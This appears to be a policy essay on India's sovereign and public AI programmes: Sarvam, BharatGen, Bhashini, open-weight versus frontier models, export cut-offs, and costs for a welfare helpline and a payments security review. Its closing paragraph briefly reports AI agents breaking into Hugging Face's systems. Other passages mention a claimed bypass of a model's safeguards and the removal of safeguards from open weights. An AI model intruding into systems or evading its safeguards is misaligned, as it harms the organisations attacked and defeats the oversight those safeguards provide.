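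A stake that small would give the public some of Sarvam's profits but almost no say in what it builds or charges. The model's licence matters more to a ministry, because a permissive one would protect the ministry against a price rise. Outlook Business's *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs* reported that Sarvam promised permissive licences after critics, including the entrepreneur Paras Chopra, asked why a taxpayer-subsidised model should be closed. Such a licence wouldn't oblige Sarvam to publish its training data or release its next model on the same terms.

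The next models may also be built for different purposes. Sarvam raised $234 million in June 2026 and plans to spend it on models for coding, cybersecurity and AI agents. These are sensible commercial choices, but a pensioner who speaks Santali will probably benefit less from them than from better speech recognition. Unless the government negotiated conditions for its support, it has little power to change the company's plans.

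### BharatGen's university-led model

BharatGen, by contrast, is led by IIT Bombay with eight other universities and institutes. At the February summit it unveiled Param2, a 17-billion-parameter model for 22 Indian languages. The project also covers speech and images. Business Today reports that BharatGen won 9.89 billion rupees from the mission, about four times Sarvam's computing bill. This too must be mostly a commitment, because it exceeds the mission's total spending by the end of 2025.

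BharatGen's award also pays for future work, and PIB says BharatGen plans models with up to trillions of parameters, so it would be wrong to conclude that BharatGen costs four times as much for a model one-sixth the size. Parameter count is also a poor guide to quality, since a small model trained on good Marathi data can easily outperform a larger one trained on little Marathi.

A university consortium has some clear advantages for public AI. It can work on languages that have few paying customers, it has no investors expecting a return, and its students take what they learn to other employers. But nine institutions are harder to coordinate than a team of fifteen, and academics get little credit for answering a ministry's calls when a service fails at night. Sarvam's business customers, such as SBI Life Insurance, give it income and a reason to keep its service working.

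A university-led model is not necessarily public. Business Today's profile lists BharatGen's members but does not say who will own the weights or on what terms others may use them. The government could settle this for both projects by making payment conditional on a permanent public licence for every model it funds. It could also require a description of the training data, so that a health department could check whether a model was trained on any medical text in Odia.

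### Bhashini's language tools

Bhashini, the Indian government's translation platform, belongs to a separate programme, the National Language Translation Mission. It hosts more than 350 models that recognise speech, translate text, read text aloud, identify languages and convert scanned pages into text. A department can connect its existing website or helpline to these models without training its own.

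Much of the research behind Bhashini comes from AI4Bharat. According to *The Indian Indigenous AI Model Map* (Madgula, 2026), AI4Bharat's IndicTrans models are open source and translate between all 22 languages listed in India's constitution, across 13 scripts. That makes Bhashini the closest of the three to earlier digital public infrastructure, since many services can share one set of tools and developers can reuse much of the work elsewhere.

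The count of 350 models is a poor measure of translation quality, which can differ widely between language pairs. A department that wants to send pension notices in Santali needs to know how often the translation changes a date or an amount, or adds or drops a "not". PIB's briefing gives the number of models but no error rates by language. Bhashini could publish those rates beside each model and name who ran the tests.

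Translation also solves only part of the access problem. An evaluation of the government's wider digital services scheme, which the ministry summarised for the parliamentary committee, found that multilingual features had helped but that disabled people and rural users had not benefited equally. The reasons given were poor connectivity, low digital literacy and uneven help from staff.

### Evidence of use

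Most official figures count what the mission has produced. In July 2026 the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told Parliament that the mission's hackathons and innovation challenges had led to 62 prototypes and 20 deployed solutions, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). In that article, ANI doesn't report how many people use the 20 solutions or whether anyone has tested them.

Sarvam's website gives the largest usage figure, more than 100 million interactions on its conversation platform, with replies in under half a second. A PIB briefing repeats this figure. It suggests that the software can handle heavy traffic, but it combines public and commercial calls in unknown proportions and doesn't show how many callers got a correct answer. Of the three government partnerships in the briefing, only the one with UIDAI clearly involves a service for the public. The agreements with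 the states of Odisha and Tamil Nadu are mainly for data centres and research.

The government also offers little evidence of benefit in other parts of its case. *India AI Stack* credits AI farm advice in Andhra Pradesh and Maharashtra with productivity gains of up to 30 to 50%, but doesn't describe a comparison group. Good rain, better seed or more ambitious farmers signing up first could explain much of the gain.

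Even the basic computing figures are hard to reconcile. Vaishnaw reported that the mission had approved 9.3 million GPU hours for 237 projects, which would keep all 38,000 chips busy for only ten days. Running Sarvam's 4,096 chips for six months would take about 18 million GPU hours. Either the official total leaves out model developers or Sarvam got far less time than the press reported.

veda.ng points out that India measured its earlier digital systems by completed transactions, such as UPI payments, but measures IndiaAI by the number of chips available. Transactions are the better measure, even though they leave out people who gave up, as they do at ration shops. For an AI service, the equivalent would be a count of problems solved.

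### The 80% claim

In November 2026 a government official said that some Indian models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of leading frontier models. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported the claim without naming the official, the models or any test. The official had a reason to present the models well, since the article was about plans to make critical departments favour Indian models.

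"Capacity" has no standard unit, so the percentage depends on the test. Suppose a domestic model and a leading model take three tests, with these invented scores:

| Test | Leading model | Domestic model | Domestic score as a share of the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 96% | 92% | 96% |
| Harder questions | 90% | 72% | 80% |
| Long, difficult tasks | 70% | 21% | 30% |

An official could truthfully say that this model reaches 80% of the leader's capacity, or 96%, or 30%, and the phrase "up to" makes it easy to choose the best result. The first test is the least useful because most current models would pass it. The 80% figure from the second test understates the gap, since the domestic model gets 28 questions in a hundred wrong and the leader gets 10 wrong.

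A single percentage could also hide what a domestic model does best. A model from Sarvam or BharatGen might recognise Maithili speech better than any frontier model, which would put it above 100% on that task. That would be a good reason to use it on a helpline in Bihar, even if it wrote much worse code.

Nothing in the report supports the 80% figure, but that doesn't prove it false. The government could let others check it by naming the model and version, the rival, the test, the language, the date and who ran the test. The date matters because leading models improve every few months, so a ratio from February may be badly out of date by November.

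A test set built from callers' real questions would be more informative than a published test, which wouldn't be enough on its own. *An intelligent way to ensure AI sovereignty* (Aneja, 2026) cites a review of 445 tests for language models in which only 16% used rigorous methods to compare models. About half were meant to measure qualities such as "reasoning" but didn't define them. Many Indian languages have no test, and questions translated from English don't reflect how people speak.

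### Dependence on imported chips

Sarvam depends on American chips to train its models, and UIDAI's new fingerprint-matching platform depends on them to run searches. The computing portal offers chips from AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google as well as NVIDIA. Having several suppliers may help with prices, but all five are American, so switching between them gives little protection against a US export ban. Manufacturing is another bottleneck, since GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country", presumably Taiwan, according to Digital India, a government website.

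Raghavan told Business Today that India is "not in that race today" on chips and will have to import them, though this might change in perhaps five years. The government is paying for chip factories and Indian processor designs, but none of its model developers can wait for them.

Dependence on foreign chips affects new models more than existing ones. If a foreign government stopped chip exports, Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model would still run on machines already in India, but developers would struggle to train a much larger successor, and the existing chips would gradually fail. India's models are therefore sovereign in the limited but useful sense that a foreign supplier can't switch them off.

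The government also depends on private domestic companies, because Yotta and the other providers own the chips on the portal. Its access lasts only as long as its contracts with them. The planned cluster of 3,000 GPUs would give the government some computing of its own, but that is fewer chips than Sarvam used.

### Whether India should build models at all

Supporters of the programme mainly argue that foreign companies have weak commercial reasons to serve India's smaller languages, that people who have trained a model understand how to adapt and test other people's, and that a government with a usable alternative can refuse a bad offer from a frontier lab. Jaspreet Bindra, who founded the consultancy AI & Beyond, told Business Today that capability "of whatever scale" is strategically important. Bindra worries that the teams have too little money, and that India sometimes takes "too much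 pride in frugality".

The funding gap between India and the frontier labs is large. Krishnadevan (2026), in *India's Sovereign AI Push Gets a Tailwind from Sarvam's Round*, calls Sarvam's $234 million round a blockbuster for an Indian startup but "a drop in the ocean" by frontier standards. Training one large model can cost $300 million or more. India is unlikely to match the frontier labs at this level of spending, so the language and skills arguments for funding its own models are stronger than the argument that it could catch up.

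Urvashi Aneja, an Indian technology policy researcher, thinks the country is concentrating on the wrong problem. Officials count the sectors, users and languages AI has reached, but those counts don't show whether it works or whom it harms. Most Indian applications also run on a few American labs' models, and Aneja objects to this dependence only where India can't negotiate the terms. Independent evaluation would help with both problems, because a state that knows how each model performs can set and enforce conditions when it buys. On this view, sovereignty can mean using American models but "choosing between them on terms India has set".

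The bargaining argument is a partial answer to Aneja. A state that finds a model unsafe in Tamil still needs another one to switch to, but it often doesn't have to build one, because it can use an open-weight model from another country. The case for building is strongest where no existing model works well enough even after local fine-tuning, and the state can only find those gaps through evaluation.

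Sahdev (2026), in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*, would move money from computing to data. Sahdev argues that computing gets cheaper without India's help, while nobody else will record the country's many languages and dialects. The idle GPUs support this argument, because they suggest that a shortage of chips isn't holding most users back. But private providers own nearly all the chips and bear most of the loss when they become obsolete, so Sahdev is mistaken to say that India is buying chips that will soon be scrap. A subsidy for renting chips is also easier to redirect than a government data centre.

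The mission's targets suggest that Aneja's criticism is fair. The ministry's list for the parliamentary committee includes 10,000 GPUs, 15 to 20 models, at least one hundred billion parameters, 570 training labs and support for 1,050 startups. All the targets are for things the mission will build, fund or teach, and none requires a model to answer a set share of farmers' questions correctly or a service to reduce the number of people who miss a benefit.

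India could add such targets and still support Sarvam and BharatGen. Both would gain from a trusted test that showed where they beat foreign models, and Sarvam already has to win business customers through direct technical comparisons. So far, India could also have paid for testing without taking money from model building. In 2025–26 the finance ministry cut the mission's budget by 12 billion rupees, largely because the mission was spending too slowly. The cut was about sixty times the five-year allocation for safe and trusted AI.

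## Deciding when public AI can replace a frontier lab's model

A ministry that wants an AI helpline next year can't wait for Indian developers to catch up with the frontier labs, and it may not need to. It has four ways to get a model:

1. **Buy access** to a closed model from a frontier lab, which runs the model on its own machines and charges by use.
2. **Run an open-weight model** from any country on computers at home.
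3. **Train a national model**, as Sarvam and BharatGen have done with public money.
4. **Pool resources** with other states to train a shared one.

Any of these can support public AI, because that depends on access and accountability, whoever wrote the code. The table compares the options.

| | Buy frontier access | Run an open-weight model | Train a national model | Pool with other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
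| Capability | Highest | About three months behind at best | Usually much further behind | Limited by what the partners contribute |
| Cost | A fee for every call | Chips and engineers, but no training | Tens of millions of dollars or more for each generation | Shared, but agreement takes time |
| Language quality | Good in large languages, uncertain in small ones | Uneven, though the state can fine-tune | Potentially the best where developers have collected local data | Best in languages the partners share |
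| Continuity of supply | The lab or its government can stop it | The downloaded copy keeps working | The model keeps working, but its successor may need imported chips | Depends on who hosts it |
| Public control | Only what the contract secures | Control of the version, logs and data, but not of the original training | Potentially full, if the funding terms require it | Partners have to agree on changes |
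| Safety testing | The lab tests it, and the state can test only its answers | The state must test it, and can keep the tested version | The state must test it, and can inspect the training data | Partners can divide the work |

### The gap in December 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. For each open-weight model, it finds when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. A government that refuses to use Chinese models therefore falls about three months further behind.

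Kimi was only 64 days behind the frontier when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The lag has grown by a day every day since, and will keep growing until someone releases a better open model. Any model a ministry puts into service falls behind in the same way. If officials take six months to test Kimi and then use it for two years, callers will end up with a model more than two and a half years behind the frontier.

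The gap also varies widely between tasks. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, puts the overall lag at four months, but at about seven on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found open models level or ahead in building websites, and furthest behind in professional work graded by experts. They also struggled with very long documents. When testers hid several facts in a text of a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), a leading closed model found 89% of them and a leading open one 41%. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, supports open AI and acknowledges that the companies selling the models ran most of these tests.

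Running the best open model also takes a lot of hardware. In Mozilla's comparison, the best model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the leader, and the best that fits on a single GPU scored 23 below. A district office with one machine therefore can't run a model that is within three months of the frontier.

Cost used to be a strong argument for open models, but that argument is now less clear. In September, Mozilla reported that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader at 60% of the price. A month later, Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) found that an open model was the best option at only 3% of budgets, down from 41% in June. Both findings can be right, because labs also sell smaller closed models that are cheap and good. Village is a software company using its own cost estimates, and its count ended days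 before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out. Still, a state that chooses an open model mainly to save money should check current prices first.

National models are harder to compare with frontier models because independent testers often leave them out. Artificial Analysis, the firm behind Raschka's index, lists no score for the original 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus, the Swiss public model. The best available estimate comes from an engineer at a company that uses Apertus, who thought it was about two years behind the best American models when it launched in September 2025.

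### Public models outside India

Apertus is the most complete public model so far. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre publish its weights, code and training data under a licence that allows commercial use. Version 1.5 came out on 24 July 2026. *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), by Public AI, which offers Apertus to users abroad, explains that the developers continued training the existing 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models instead of starting again. The new version can read images, reason before it answers and handle four times as much text at once. The developers plan version 2.0 for 2027.

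People had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September 2026, but the project's community lead knew of only about 70 outside deployments (Ibrahim, 2026, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). One of the best is in the canton of Ticino, which chose Apertus to translate administrative documents. Its migration office benefits most because it handles personal papers in several languages. Apertus suits this work because translation is one of its strengths, running it in-house keeps the papers away from commercial providers, and the canton doesn't need a model that can write software.

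Answering the public's questions has proved harder. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tried Apertus in ZüriCityGPT, a tool that answers residents' questions about the city. Ibrahim reports that Liip cares most about *faithfulness*, meaning that the sources support every part of an answer. Version 1.5 improved and was more likely to decline to answer when it lacked information, but it still trailed commercial models on faithfulness, and Liip has not used it for clients. The search software also contributed to some errors. Apertus gave the wrong population for Zurich partly because the software had retrieved an outdated document. A benefits helpline would need both the model and the search software to work.

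Apertus's developers say they are not trying to compete with frontier models. In the EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), project leader Imanol Schlag says the aim is trustworthy, transparent AI for others to build on. That is a reasonable aim, but a model has to be good enough for someone to build on it. *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026) reports that the researchers had no direct feedback from real-world use until September 2026, when the Swiss company Proton added Apertus to its assistant.

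Even a fully open model can draw criticism. In its assessment *Apertus v1.5*, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin gave the public summary of Apertus's training data a C for transparency. The developers disclosed in the summary that they used crawlers, programs that collect web pages automatically, but not how they used them.

Singapore's SEA-LION project adapts existing models, including Apertus, to Southeast Asian languages. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which runs the project, told Ibrahim that researchers need to know exactly what data went into a model, and few developers disclose it. Teo also accepts that full openness rules out some data and so reduces performance somewhat. The Apertus version of SEA-LION shows how public projects can help one another without a treaty. Switzerland paid for most of the training, so Singapore could concentrate on the languages it knows.

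Latam-GPT is a more formal attempt at pooling. Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, leads it with about 60 institutions from 15 countries. They trained it on more than 300 billion tokens of Spanish and Portuguese, according to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026). Its promoters argue that Spanish makes up only about 4% of large models' training data and Portuguese about 2%, so those models miss much of the region's culture and institutions.

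But the project runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. In October 2026 Microsoft agreed to give it $250,000 in Azure credits until February 2027. The agreement doesn't specify the terms on which outsiders may use or modify the model. The partners have pooled their data and expertise but still depend on an American company for machines. TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026), on a regional AI index, helps explain why. Brazil has roughly nine-tenths of the computing capacity in the countries the index covers, and Germany has 29 times as much. The index's publishers want the region to share its efforts, but Brazil would be contributing nearly all the computing capacity.

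A consortium of universities and companies built EuroLLM with EU support to cover all the Union's official languages. Its developers report that the 22-billion-parameter version scored 69.8% on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They report 67.9% for Apertus, which is three times the size, and 80.1% for Olmo, a fully open American model with 32 billion parameters. Openness therefore can't explain the whole gap. Olmo concentrates on English, so the European models may have given up some general ability to cover more languages.

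### What public projects can afford

Apertus trained on 4,096 GPUs for six months, according to its description on LM Studio, an application for running models locally. That is about 18 million GPU hours. The lowest unsubsidised price for an H100 chip on India's computing portal is 153 rupees an hour, so the same time would cost about 2.75 billion rupees, or roughly $31 million at 90 rupees to the dollar. This is about a tenth of the $300 million to $400 million that Stinckwich and colleagues gave for training a large model. The estimate leaves out salaries and failed experiments, and Switzerland didn't pay this price because it used its own supercomputer.

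At the same price, Microsoft's $250,000 in credits would rent 4,096 chips for about a day and a half. Latam-GPT has other support, but a project of this size can adapt an existing model far more easily than it can train a competitive one from scratch.

Several countries could together afford a $400 million training run, but they would have to repeat it because the resulting model would be only months ahead of free ones. So for most services, the realistic options are to buy access or to run someone else's open model with some fine-tuning for local languages.

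### The June 2026 cut-off

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that two of its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were subject to export controls. Anthropic would need a licence to provide them outside the United States or to any foreigner inside it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites an official as saying that the department acted after another company claimed to have got around Mythos's safeguards. Anthropic cut off all customers, including Americans, to make sure it complied.

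The US government restored access for a group of American companies and agencies on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to trusted partners that month, reportedly at the government's request.

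Good relations with Washington gave little protection. Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days. According to The Wire's *Days After Reports of 'Allowing' India*, India had just reportedly joined a select group of countries with access to Anthropic's cybersecurity model.

An organisation can also depend on a model without realising it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients that such controls can apply to internal tools, AI agents and any system that automatically sends requests to a restricted model. A ministry might buy a document-search product from an Indian company and learn that it relied on Fable only when access was cut off.

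This was the clearest test so far of what happens when a government withdraws a frontier model, and it supports a narrower conclusion than many advocates of sovereign AI draw. The order covered two new models, but Anthropic's other models kept working, as TechRepublic's *India’s Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits* points out, so a helpline that could fall back on an older one could have stayed open. Without a fallback, a service taking 300,000 calls a day would have lost 5.7 million calls before access returned. A future order could be broader or last longer, so a state can't count on getting access back in three weeks.

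Open-weight models carry a different risk, because most of the best ones are Chinese. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but exempts technology that open-source releases have already made public. India could keep using a Kimi model it had downloaded, but it might not get the next one if Beijing used the rules to discourage companies from publishing weights. India's model would still work but would fall further behind each month, which is much less urgent than a helpline stopping overnight.

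### Arguments over dependence

Vivek Raghavan, co-founder of Sarvam, thinks India's problem goes beyond cut-offs. In Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026), he compares foreign AI to the colonial cotton trade, in which India exported raw cotton and bought back cloth. He argues that foreign companies use Indians' questions to improve their models, and Indians then pay for the improved models.

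The comparison fits free consumer chatbots best. A government can write a contract that forbids a lab to train on its citizens' calls, though it would have trouble checking compliance. It can also run a foreign open-weight model at home, so that no calls leave the country. Raghavan's argument is therefore a good reason to run models in India, but a weaker reason to train them there. Sarvam's own business reflects this difference. On the day of the report, it opened Token Factory, a service that offers both Sarvam's and foreign models on GPUs in India. Sarvam also stands to gain if the government accepts its co-founder's warning.

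*Why India Needs AI Sovereignty* (Srinivasan, 2026), a newspaper-style column, sets a more practical goal for India, which is to own enough of each layer that no single decision in Washington, Beijing or Silicon Valley can switch off a hospital or a court. It calls for tested fallback systems for critical services by 2030, along with at least two credible Indian models. A fallback would have helped in June and costs much less than a frontier model, so 2030 seems late.

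Mozilla bases its case for open AI on ownership. Its example is a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that made them. Public AI wants institutions to share the work of running models as well, and offers Apertus through what it calls an inference utility. These arguments are strong where the market has failed to provide something, but weaker for a task that several competing companies already do well.

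Mozilla surveyed developers and found that open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which it attributes more to poor tools than to poor models. Among 192 developers in South Asia, 39% named security, privacy or compliance as a challenge, and 31% named a lack of specialised support. A government that owns its model's weights is free of the lab's control, but it also loses the help of the lab's engineers.

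One danger critics see in the sovereign version of the argument is that "sovereignty" becomes a reason to subsidise domestic companies. Phenomenal World made a similar complaint about India's earlier platforms. Requiring government departments to buy Indian models would give Sarvam and a few others a protected market and less reason to improve their models' Santali.

The other danger is that a sovereign model frees the state from outside limits. Frontier labs forbid some uses of their models, and governments resent it. Chatham House reports that in June 2026 the US administration told its agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict how the government uses their technology. A company's terms of use are a poor substitute for a statute, and nobody elected the people who write them. But in a country whose police use facial recognition without a specific law, a home-grown model with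 no such terms would remove one of the few limits that exist. Making public money conditional on open licences, independent testing and legal limits on use, as advocates of public AI propose, is a good answer to both dangers. India has attached few such conditions so far.

### The proposal to avoid foreign frontier models

In November 2026, unnamed Indian officials told Business Standard that the government was likely to push critical sectors such as defence and aerospace towards Indian AI. It might ask critical central and state government departments to avoid frontier models and agents from non-Indian companies completely. The government had not issued an order.

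Defence has the best case for replacing a frontier lab's model. It is already developing air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks and so can't use a model that a lab serves over the internet. They can run an open-weight model, wherever its developers live. The officials' wording leaves it unclear whether a department could still download Kimi or Ergo. If not, the rule would exclude the models that best combine capability with independence.

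These departments can estimate the loss of capability only roughly, because the government hasn't published test results for Indian models on the work they do. One method uses Mozilla's figures, which show that the length of software task closed models can complete half the time has doubled about every 5.5 months. For a model *L* months behind, that length is therefore shorter by a factor of 2^(*L* ÷ 5.5).

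| Months behind the frontier | Example | Closed models handle tasks longer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | Open-weight models, by Mozilla's estimate | 1.7 |
| 12 | Illustrative | 4.5 |
| 24 | Apertus at launch, by one engineer's estimate | 21 |

If the closed model can complete a twelve-hour job, the model in the first row can complete one of about seven hours, and the model in the last row one of about 35 minutes. The calculation assumes steady progress and concerns software, so it is of little use for judging how well a model would translate a pension notice. But for an aerospace team that uses AI agents to write flight software, the difference between seven hours and 35 minutes would probably decide whether the agents were useful.

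Timing is another problem. Several of the twelve developers in the IndiaAI Mission are still building models they plan to release over the next 12 to 15 months. An immediate and complete ban would leave departments with fewer models to choose from, and some staff would probably use foreign chatbots on their own phones, where nobody keeps logs.

A better rule would separate where a model runs from who trained it. It could require departments to keep sensitive data on machines they control and to justify each use of a foreign-hosted service, while letting them run any model that passes their tests. Indian developers would still benefit wherever their models were best for the job.

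### A benefits advice line in 22 languages

Suppose the central government wants a phone line that explains welfare rules in all 22 languages listed in the constitution. It would handle about 110 million calls a year, or 300,000 a day, which is the planned daily capacity of the ration system's assistant. It would look up the relevant rule and explain it, but couldn't decide who is eligible.

Each call might have eight exchanges. In each one, the software sends the model about 3,000 tokens (instructions, the rule and the conversation so far), and the model writes about 150. That makes 24,000 tokens in and 1,200 out per call. Many models split text in Indian scripts into more tokens than English text, so the real figures could be higher.

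Apertus is useful for a cost estimate because its prices are public, though it may well be poor at Maithili. modelcompare.dev's *Apertus v1.5 70B* lists a commercial host's price of $0.87 per million input tokens and $3.10 per million output tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Public AI* gives $0.11 per million tokens for the 8-billion-parameter version, averaged over input and output. The other two rows below assume that a frontier model costs ten times as much as the larger Apertus, and that 200 H100s, rented in India at the unsubsidised 153 rupees an hour, could handle the busiest hours.

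| Option | Cost per call | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B, hosted abroad | $0.003 | $0.3 million |
| Apertus 70B, hosted abroad | $0.025 | $2.7 million |
| Open-weight model on 200 chips in India | $0.027 | $3.0 million |
| Frontier model | $0.25 | $27 million |

These figures cover only the language model. The state also has to pay for phone lines, speech recognition and staff, whichever model it picks. A chip shortage is not the obstacle, since most of the 38,000 GPUs on India's portal were idle in March.

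The frontier model would cost about 22 cents more per call than the larger Apertus. If it gave four more correct answers per hundred calls, each mistake avoided would cost about $5.50. That may be worth paying when a mistake costs someone a day's wages and a bus fare. If it gave only one more correct answer per hundred calls, each mistake avoided would cost $22, and the state could probably help more people by spending the money on human advisers. The decision therefore depends on the difference in accuracy on Indian welfare questions, which nobody can look up.

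The state should measure that in each language. It could write 400 questions per language, or 8,800 in all, and have officials check the answers. It should grade each answer on whether the published rule supports every part of it, as Liip does. Suppose it requires 90% accuracy, and gets these invented results:

| Language | Frontier model | Open-weight model in India | Indian model | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
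| Hindi | 96% | 94% | 94% | Open-weight |
| Tamil | 95% | 93% | 94% | Open-weight |
| Maithili | 88% | 84% | 93% | Indian |
| Santali | 79% | 71% | 82% | Human staff |

With 400 questions, a score of 93% could reflect a true accuracy of about 90% to 95%, so the passes in Tamil and Maithili are narrow and those languages need testing with more questions. In Hindi the frontier model is slightly better, but the open-weight one is good enough, much cheaper, and keeps information about callers' illnesses and debts on machines in India. No model is good enough in Santali. If 1% of calls are in Santali, that is 3,000 a day, which 75 advisers could handle at 40 calls each.

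On these results, public AI can replace a frontier lab's model for this service, though the Zurich tests suggest that real results may be worse. If only the frontier model passes in Hindi, the state should buy it and keep an open-weight model ready as a fallback, rather than give callers more wrong answers for the sake of independence.

Safety testing is manageable too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that publishing the weights of a dangerous model creates an irreversible risk of misuse. People can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. This is a serious concern for developers deciding whether to publish such weights, but it matters less for this helpline, because callers never get the weights and the state can keep the version it tested. The state would still have to test whether callers can trick the assistant into revealing someone else's record, because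 no lab will do that for it.

### Finding software flaws

Suppose instead that NPCI wants an AI model to search UPI's software for flaws that criminals could exploit. A slightly weaker model gives slightly more wrong answers on the helpline, but in this search it may miss the one flaw that attackers find using a better model.

Open-weight models are also further behind at this work. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best one, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI put the gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

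AISI describes those months as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix flaws before anyone can download the same abilities without safeguards. A defender who uses only open models gives up that time. Attackers already have GLM-5.3. Epoch AI reports that it turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. If NPCI had to use an Indian model that was weaker than GLM-5.3 at this work, it would be defending the country's payments with a worse tool than any criminal could download for free.

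The Indian government has treated the threat as urgent. ORF Middle East reports that in April 2026, after Anthropic introduced an earlier Mythos model, India's finance minister called an emergency meeting with the central bank, NPCI and the national cybersecurity agency. It also reports that a Singaporean minister told parliament in May not to assume the country would always have early access to every frontier model. If India banned all foreign frontier models, it would have to refuse early access even when a lab offered it.

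Continuity matters less for code review than for the helpline, because a 19-day cut-off would delay the review but wouldn't stop payments. Secrecy is the harder problem. NPCI would have to send its code to a foreign company to get a list of UPI's flaws, and that list would be extremely useful to a hostile government. NPCI could limit the risk by removing passwords and keys, sending one component at a time, fixing each flaw quickly, and negotiating terms under which the lab keeps nothing.

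NPCI should also keep a strong open-weight model on its own machines. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used an earlier GLM model to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. An open-weight model may miss flaws that a frontier model would find, but NPCI can still use it if an attack comes while access to the frontier model is cut off.
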